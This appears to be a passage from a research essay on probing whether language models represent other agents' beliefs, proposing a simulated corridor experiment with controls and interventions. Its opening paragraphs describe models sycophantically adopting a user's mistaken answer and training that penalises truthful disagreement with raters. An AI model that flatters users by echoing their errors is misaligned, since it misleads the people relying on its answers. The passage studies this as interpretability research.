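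The model's answer is more informative when it contradicts the engineer's opinion. If the model labels the program insecure when the engineer thinks it is secure, and another expert confirms the model's answer, the model can't simply have copied the engineer's opinion. But an engineer who rates answers during training will mark this one as wrong, so training penalises the answers that would show that the model relies on the truth.

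Researchers have started to measure how far a model leans towards a mistaken user. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied models that reason in writing after a user suggests a wrong answer. At the end of each sentence, the researchers used the activations to predict

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{P(\text{user's answer})}.$$

The predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in the best case and 48% in the smallest model. In most models, the activations were more informative than the reasoning text, but in one model a text-only classifier did better. The ratio measures which answer the model favors. It doesn't show that the model represents the user's belief as a belief, or that the model still encodes the correct answer after adopting the user's.

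In the card games, probes often recovered better estimates than the models gave when asked, so reading the activations could in principle get around a misleading answer. But if the engineer labels the probe's training data, the labels will be wrong wherever the engineer is wrong, and the probe may learn to predict the engineer's opinion. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed on tasks people can't check, because nobody would have the correct answers to compare with the probe's.

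## How to design an experiment with partial observation

A simulator stores what each agent believes, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) used this in *Machine Theory of Mind* to test whether a network could learn about false beliefs by watching agents in small mazes.

Each agent was a neural network with a memory. It saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and had learned to walk to a star and then to whichever of four objects it preferred. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the objects would instantly swap places. An agent too far away to see the swap behaved as if it had not happened.

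The observer was another network, which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on 40 agents and tested on 40 others. It learned to predict what an agent would do next from four past episodes of the agent's behaviour and the current episode so far.

In the main test, an agent saw its preferred object, walked away to the star and could then turn back. The agent became much less likely to turn back if a swap happened within its view, but its behaviour didn't change if the swap happened out of view. The observer predicted both patterns, even though it could see every swap. It was less exact about where an agent's view ended, and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. Its predictions were much the same when its training had included no swaps.

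A network can therefore learn to predict behaviour based on false beliefs without any labels for beliefs. This is weaker evidence that the observer represented those beliefs, because it could make similar predictions by learning only that distant squares rarely affect an agent's next step. In a further experiment, the agents also reported where they thought each object was, and the observer learned to predict these reports, but this training used the agents' beliefs as labels.

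The observer could hardly distinguish agents with a 7 × 7 view from agents with a 9 × 9 view, and it couldn't infer which object a blind agent preferred. These differences have little or no effect on behaviour.

The observer had a great advantage over a language model, because it saw the whole maze and every step the agent took. Rabinowitz and colleagues left limiting the observer's view to future work. A successor, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), still uses records of movement and trains on labelled beliefs.

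*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) hides part of an interaction from a learner. In a 5 × 5 grid, a speaker sees a goal and sends a message, and a listener walks to the goal. The learner gets the message and the listener's moves, but not the goal or the starting point. It found the goal about half the time, and its wrong answers were nearly always one step away. But it needed a working model of the grid and had to assume that both agents act rationally.

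In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer only on agents' statements, which is closer to a language model's situation. The agents wrote equations with operators that each had a true and a false meaning, and some agents mostly used the true meanings. When there was such a group of truthful agents, a probe could predict whether the network would complete an equation truthfully, even for operators left out of the probe's training. However, every equation began with the agent's name, and the agents' beliefs didn't depend on anything they had seen.

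### A corridor, a parcel and two logs

In the following design, the agents have a partial view and can hold false beliefs, and the model receives only their words. Nobody has run this experiment, so its numbers are calculations rather than results.

A corridor runs from north to south, with a room at each end and a parcel in one of them. A simulated agent called Ana looks into one room, which is enough to work out where the parcel is. She then stays in the corridor, where she can't see into either room. In half of the documents, somebody moves the parcel to the other room without her noticing, so she still believes it is in the first. Another agent, Ben, looks into a room after the move.

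Both agents keep a log, and neither can read the other's. Each entry records where the agent is standing and labels the parcel "near" or "far". This label matches the agent's belief 65% of the time. A transformer learns to predict both logs, combined into one document. It never receives the parcel's location, what the agents saw or what they believe.

Suppose that Ana makes three entries:

| Ana's entry | Where she is | Where the remark suggests the parcel is |
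|---|---|---|
| Starts at the north end, "near" | north | north |
| Walks to the other end, "far" | south | north |
| Stays, "near" | south | south |

Two remarks favour the north room and one wrongly favours the south room. That remark cancels one of the other two, so an ideal reader gives a 65% chance that Ana believes the parcel is in the north room. If all three remarks had favoured the north room, the chance would be 86%.

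The words "near" and "far" can be interpreted only with Ana's position, which the reader has to work out from her moves. Each word on its own is unrelated to her belief, so a linear probe fitted to the individual words in the usual way does no better than guessing. If a probe could get the answer by counting words, its success on a network's activations would be hard to interpret.

Ben's log also makes the parcel's real location unrelated to Ana's belief, because the parcel moves half the time. A network that tracked the parcel instead of her belief, or mixed up the two agents, would do no better than chance at identifying what she believes.

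With three entries, the arithmetic is short, but Ana's log has only 64 possible forms, which a network could memorise. The actual experiment should use longer logs with weaker evidence. With 21 entries that each fit her belief 56% of the time, an ideal reader would identify her belief correctly about 71% of the time, and there would be more than four trillion possible logs. In some logs, the agents should look into a room again and update their beliefs. The log would record that they looked, but not what they saw.

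The exact posterior is still easy to calculate. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), simulators list every possible hidden target and compute the posterior before each step. Here the list has only four items at any moment, one per combination of Ana's belief and Ben's. After a second look, the calculation must also account for a possible change of belief, as in a hidden Markov model.

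### Four things to vary

The experiment starts from the setting described above and changes one thing at a time. The last column gives the accuracy of an ideal reader who has seen three of Ana's entries.

| What varies | Settings | Ideal reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How often a remark fits the belief | 50%, 55%, 65% or 80% | 50%, 57%, 72% or 90% |
| Whether later remarks depend on the belief | yes, or no because the logs turn to the weather | 72% either way |
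| Documents that end by disclosing the belief | 0%, 1% or 10% | 72%, since the test documents have no disclosures |
| Agents who conceal their belief | none or half | 72% or 61% |

The settings for evidence and later remarks correspond to the two conditions under which training favours representing a hidden state. If the logs cover only the weather after the third entry, the reader still has the same evidence about Ana's belief, but the belief no longer helps predict the later entries.

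A disclosure is a closing line such as "Ana thought the parcel was in the north room". Like a confession or a revealed poker card, it could teach a network what the earlier words indicated. It also rewards the network for retaining information about Ana's belief through the talk about the weather. When predicting the disclosed room, an ideal reader saves an average of 0.18 bits compared with one who always assigns each room 50%. If 10% of documents contain a disclosure, the saving averages 0.018 bits per document. Predicting one more remark about the parcel would save about 0.015 bits. Disclosure and later remarks partly substitute for each other, so researchers should test every combination of these two settings.

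These savings are small, so training will need many documents. A simulator can produce millions of them cheaply.

Agents who conceal their belief choose "near" or "far" at random, so no reader can exceed 50% accuracy on them, while the maximum for the other agents remains 72%. Researchers should report the two groups separately, because an average of 61% could combine accuracy far below 72% on open agents with accuracy above 50% on concealers, which would indicate a leak. To test imperfect concealment, a second version could have concealers' remarks fit their beliefs 55% of the time. In both versions, disclosures should be equally common for all agents. Otherwise, the network would learn mostly from the agents whose beliefs are disclosed more often.

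### Two generators with the same text

The experiment also needs a case in which success is impossible. Suppose that frank agents choose the fitting word 65% of the time, while contrary agents choose the wrong word 65% of the time. A log is then as likely to come from a frank agent who believes the parcel is in the north room as from a contrary agent who believes it is in the south room. Because the parcel is equally likely to be in either room, both groups produce every possible log with the same probability.

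If the two groups are equally common, the best possible accuracy in predicting an agent's belief is 50%, however long the log is. A probe that reliably does better is using an unintended clue in the data. For example, the program for contrary agents may produce slightly longer logs, or the order of the documents may reveal the labels.

The network can still predict the text well without any information about the belief, as in the example of people walking towards or away from tea. After three remarks that favour the north room, it should give a 61% chance that the next one will too.

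This pair also shows how much a probe depends on its labels. With the same network, a probe trained only on frank agents could be right 72% of the time on frank agents and 28% of the time on contrary ones. The activations indicate which room the remarks favour, and the probe learns from the labels how that relates to what the agent believes.

### What counts as a good score

An ideal reader chooses the most probable belief after every text. If $x$ is the text and $z$ is the belief, the reader's accuracy is the average over all texts of

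$$\max_z p(z \mid x).$$

A probe reads activations that the network computed from $x$, so it can't do better than this on average. With three entries, the ideal reader is right whenever at least two remarks fit Ana's belief, which gives

$$0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 \approx 72\%.$$

A probe that scores 70% is therefore close to the ceiling, though that would be a poor score on many other tests. If a probe reliably scores 85%, it is using information besides the text preceding the disclosure, and researchers should look for the leak before interpreting the results. Test documents may have appeared in the probe's training data, or the probe's input may include activations from a position after the disclosure. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) applies the same reasoning to real datasets, where researchers have to estimate the lowest possible error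 from uncertain labels.

The word "reliably" matters because accuracy varies more in small samples. With 20 test documents, the standard error is ten percentage points, so 85% could easily be luck. With 1,000 documents, it is 1.4 points, which makes luck an implausible explanation. The ceiling also depends on the test documents. When all three remarks agree, the ideal reader is right 86% of the time, so a score of 85% on those documents alone would be normal.

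As in the toy encyclopedia, accuracy can't show whether the network represents degrees of confidence, so researchers should check whether the decoded probability is about 65% when the remarks are split and 86% when they agree.

Even if a probe is about as accurate as an ideal reader, that doesn't show that the network learned anything from training. In the easiest setting that Abdullah X tested, an ideal reader could identify the hidden state 55.7% of the time, and a probe identified it 55.1% of the time. But probes for the posterior did about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one.

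### Controls

The most important comparison is with an untrained network of the same size. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth variable from a random network if the network is wide enough. In the paper's simulation with two hidden variables, about 100 random units were enough for nearly perfect decoding.

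They also reversed the test and predicted the activations from the hidden variables. With 1,024 units, the hidden variables explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations and 99% in a network trained with strong weight decay to recover them. A language model has to encode far more than Ana's belief, so her belief should also explain only a small share of the variation in its activations, but a larger share than in an untrained network.

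Researchers should also train the same probe on the raw text, with as many labelled examples as they use for the activations. A linear probe fails on the individual words in this world, but one with hidden layers could learn to combine positions and remarks. If it does as well on the text as on the activations, the probe may be computing the hidden state itself instead of reading it from the activations.

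A probe can sometimes decode the correct posterior from a network that never calculated it. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the mistake of ignoring this possibility the "readout fallacy". They compared trained networks with a "copycat" network that only passes its input along. A probe can decode the posterior from the copycat because the input contains everything needed to calculate it. They therefore also tried to reconstruct the input from the activations. Networks trained to combine two noisy signals retained about as much of the input as the copycat did.

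For Ana's log, researchers could test whether a probe can recover the order of the remarks. Two remarks for the north room and one for the south room give the same posterior in any order, so a network that stores only the posterior would lose the order. Recovering the order would suggest that the network stores a record of the remarks. But a transformer may well store both, so this result wouldn't rule out a separate representation of the posterior.

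A further check is whether the probe can learn labels that have no meaning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising the words. These are their results for ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
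| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real parts of speech, but much better at memorising. In the short version of the corridor world, an experimenter could assign a random belief to each of the 64 possible logs. A probe that learns these random labels could have memorised the real ones too.

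In the longer version almost every log is new, so the experimenter has to assign random labels differently. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles complete sequences of labels between documents. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. This matters here because an ideal reader becomes more confident as a log goes on, and a probe could predict this growing confidence from the position alone.

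Accuracy on a control task isn't a pure measure of a probe's capacity, because success on random labels may partly reflect how easily the activations reveal each word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the more flexible of two methods reached 74% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that it was more selective.

The probe should also work on agents and worlds that were not in its training data. For example, researchers could train it on Ana and test it on Ben, or train it on parcels and test on keys in an east-west corridor. The network needs to have read about keys, but the probe should get no labels for them. A harder test would add agents whose remarks match their beliefs at a different rate, which the reader has to infer from the log.

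### Interventions on a belief

None of these comparisons shows that the network uses what the probe decodes, but changing the network's activations can test this. Suppose that Ana is at the north end and all her remarks so far favour the north room. A good predictor gives a 61% chance that her next remark is "near". Pushing the activations along the probe's direction, towards an equally confident belief in the south room, should reduce that chance to 39% without changing the predictions for Ben's remarks.

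Any large change to the activations may disturb the output, so the experiment needs a baseline, but random directions of the same length are a weak one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped activations in models that mention several candidate answers while reasoning. The swaps made the model mention the intended candidate next in 70% of cases. Random noise of the same size did so in only 0.3% of cases, but activations from a random position in the same text did so in 8.6%. The swaps hardly ever changed the final answer, so the measured effect depends on which output is chosen.

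Another useful comparison is to push the network towards the wrong belief. When Abdullah X replaced a network's activations with the average for a chosen hidden state, the predictions moved closer to those for that state, even where the symbols barely revealed it. But in those cases, the average for the wrong state worked almost equally well, so the improvement depended little on the choice of state.

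Researchers should repeat the probes and interventions throughout training, because the results can depend on when they test. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a small transformer first memorised its data and only later developed a linear code for truth. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that a probe can read a variable at a stage of training when pushing along the probe's direction still has no effect. Researchers should also train several networks for each setting, each from a different random starting point. Five is a reasonable number to begin with, since Agarwal and colleagues found nearly identical errors across five.

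If a network was trained with disclosures, researchers can also add the words "Ana thought the parcel was in the" and compare the network's prediction with the probe's. They should do this in a separate run, as in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), so that the added words don't affect the activations the probe reads. A network trained without disclosures has had no examples of such sentences, so failing to complete one would be weak evidence that it doesn't represent Ana's belief.

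### What each outcome would show

Three hypotheses make different predictions about this experiment. A network might encode the full posterior over the agents' beliefs, whether or not that helps it predict the text. It might encode only the predictive state, and stop encoding Ana's belief when the logs change topic to the weather. Or it might rely on surface statistics, such as recent words and their frequencies, without estimating beliefs. "Baselines" in the table means the probe's scores on raw text and on untrained networks.

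| Outcome | Full posterior | Predictive state only | Surface statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the logs are about the parcel, the probe is near 72% and well above the baselines | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
| While the logs are about the parcel, the probe only matches the baselines | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | fits |
| After the logs turn to the weather, the probe stays near 72% even without disclosures in training | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
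| After the logs turn to the weather, the probe drops to the baselines without disclosures but stays higher with them | doesn't fit | fits | doesn't fit |
| Two logs have the same recent entries but different earlier evidence, and the network predicts the same next remark | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | fits |
| With frank and contrary agents mixed equally, the probe is reliably above 50% | no verdict, because of a flaw | no verdict, because of a flaw | no verdict, because of a flaw |

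Logs that switch to the weather are the most informative, because until the switch the posterior and the predictive state require the same distinctions. Their results could still be ambiguous. A network might retain a faint trace of Ana's belief because nothing in training removed it. It might also drop the belief from its current activations and recalculate it from the earlier entries once a disclosure begins. Probing the opening words of a disclosure would help to detect this recalculation.

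The baselines are essential in every case. If a probe gets 70% on the trained network and 69% on the raw text, the result is close to the ceiling but doesn't favour any of the hypotheses. An intervention that changes Ana's next remark but not Ben's would be much stronger evidence against the surface-statistics hypothesis than the probe's score alone.

### From a corridor to people

A clear success would show that a network can learn to represent an agent's belief from text alone, at least when the belief has two possible values and affects the words in a fixed way. People have beliefs about many things, and each person expresses them differently. Ana's belief is also a single variable in a program, while a person may have no definite opinion until asked. The logs, like the artificial languages, also contain little else for a network to learn.

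If the network fails to represent the belief, that wouldn't settle whether language models can represent people's beliefs either. Tracking the belief improves prediction of the next remark by only about 0.015 bits, so a small network might not learn to track it even if a larger network, or one trained on more data, would.

Several additions would bring the experiment closer to human writing. Researchers could give each agent its own way of talking, which a reader would have to infer along with the agent's beliefs. A language model could write the logs in ordinary English from a prompt that includes the agent's belief. Researchers could still compute the ceiling exactly by running this model with each possible belief and recording the probability of every word, as Jerpelea did for the planted variable. Mixing these logs into a much larger collection of ordinary text would test whether a network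 still learns to track beliefs when they matter for only 1% of its training data.

The last step would use people playing a computer game. Each participant could see part of a building and send free-form messages about it, with rewards for informing or misleading a partner. The game would record what each person saw, and participants would report privately where they thought the parcel was. These reports would be better labels for their beliefs than an outsider's guesses, though people can misreport what they believe.

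Nobody could calculate the exact ceiling for such messages, because nobody knows how likely a person with a given belief is to write each sentence. The best available predictor would give only a lower limit on that ceiling, so a surprisingly high score would no longer prove that information had leaked. Researchers would have to rely more on new participants and new buildings, and on the checks they had already tested in the corridor.
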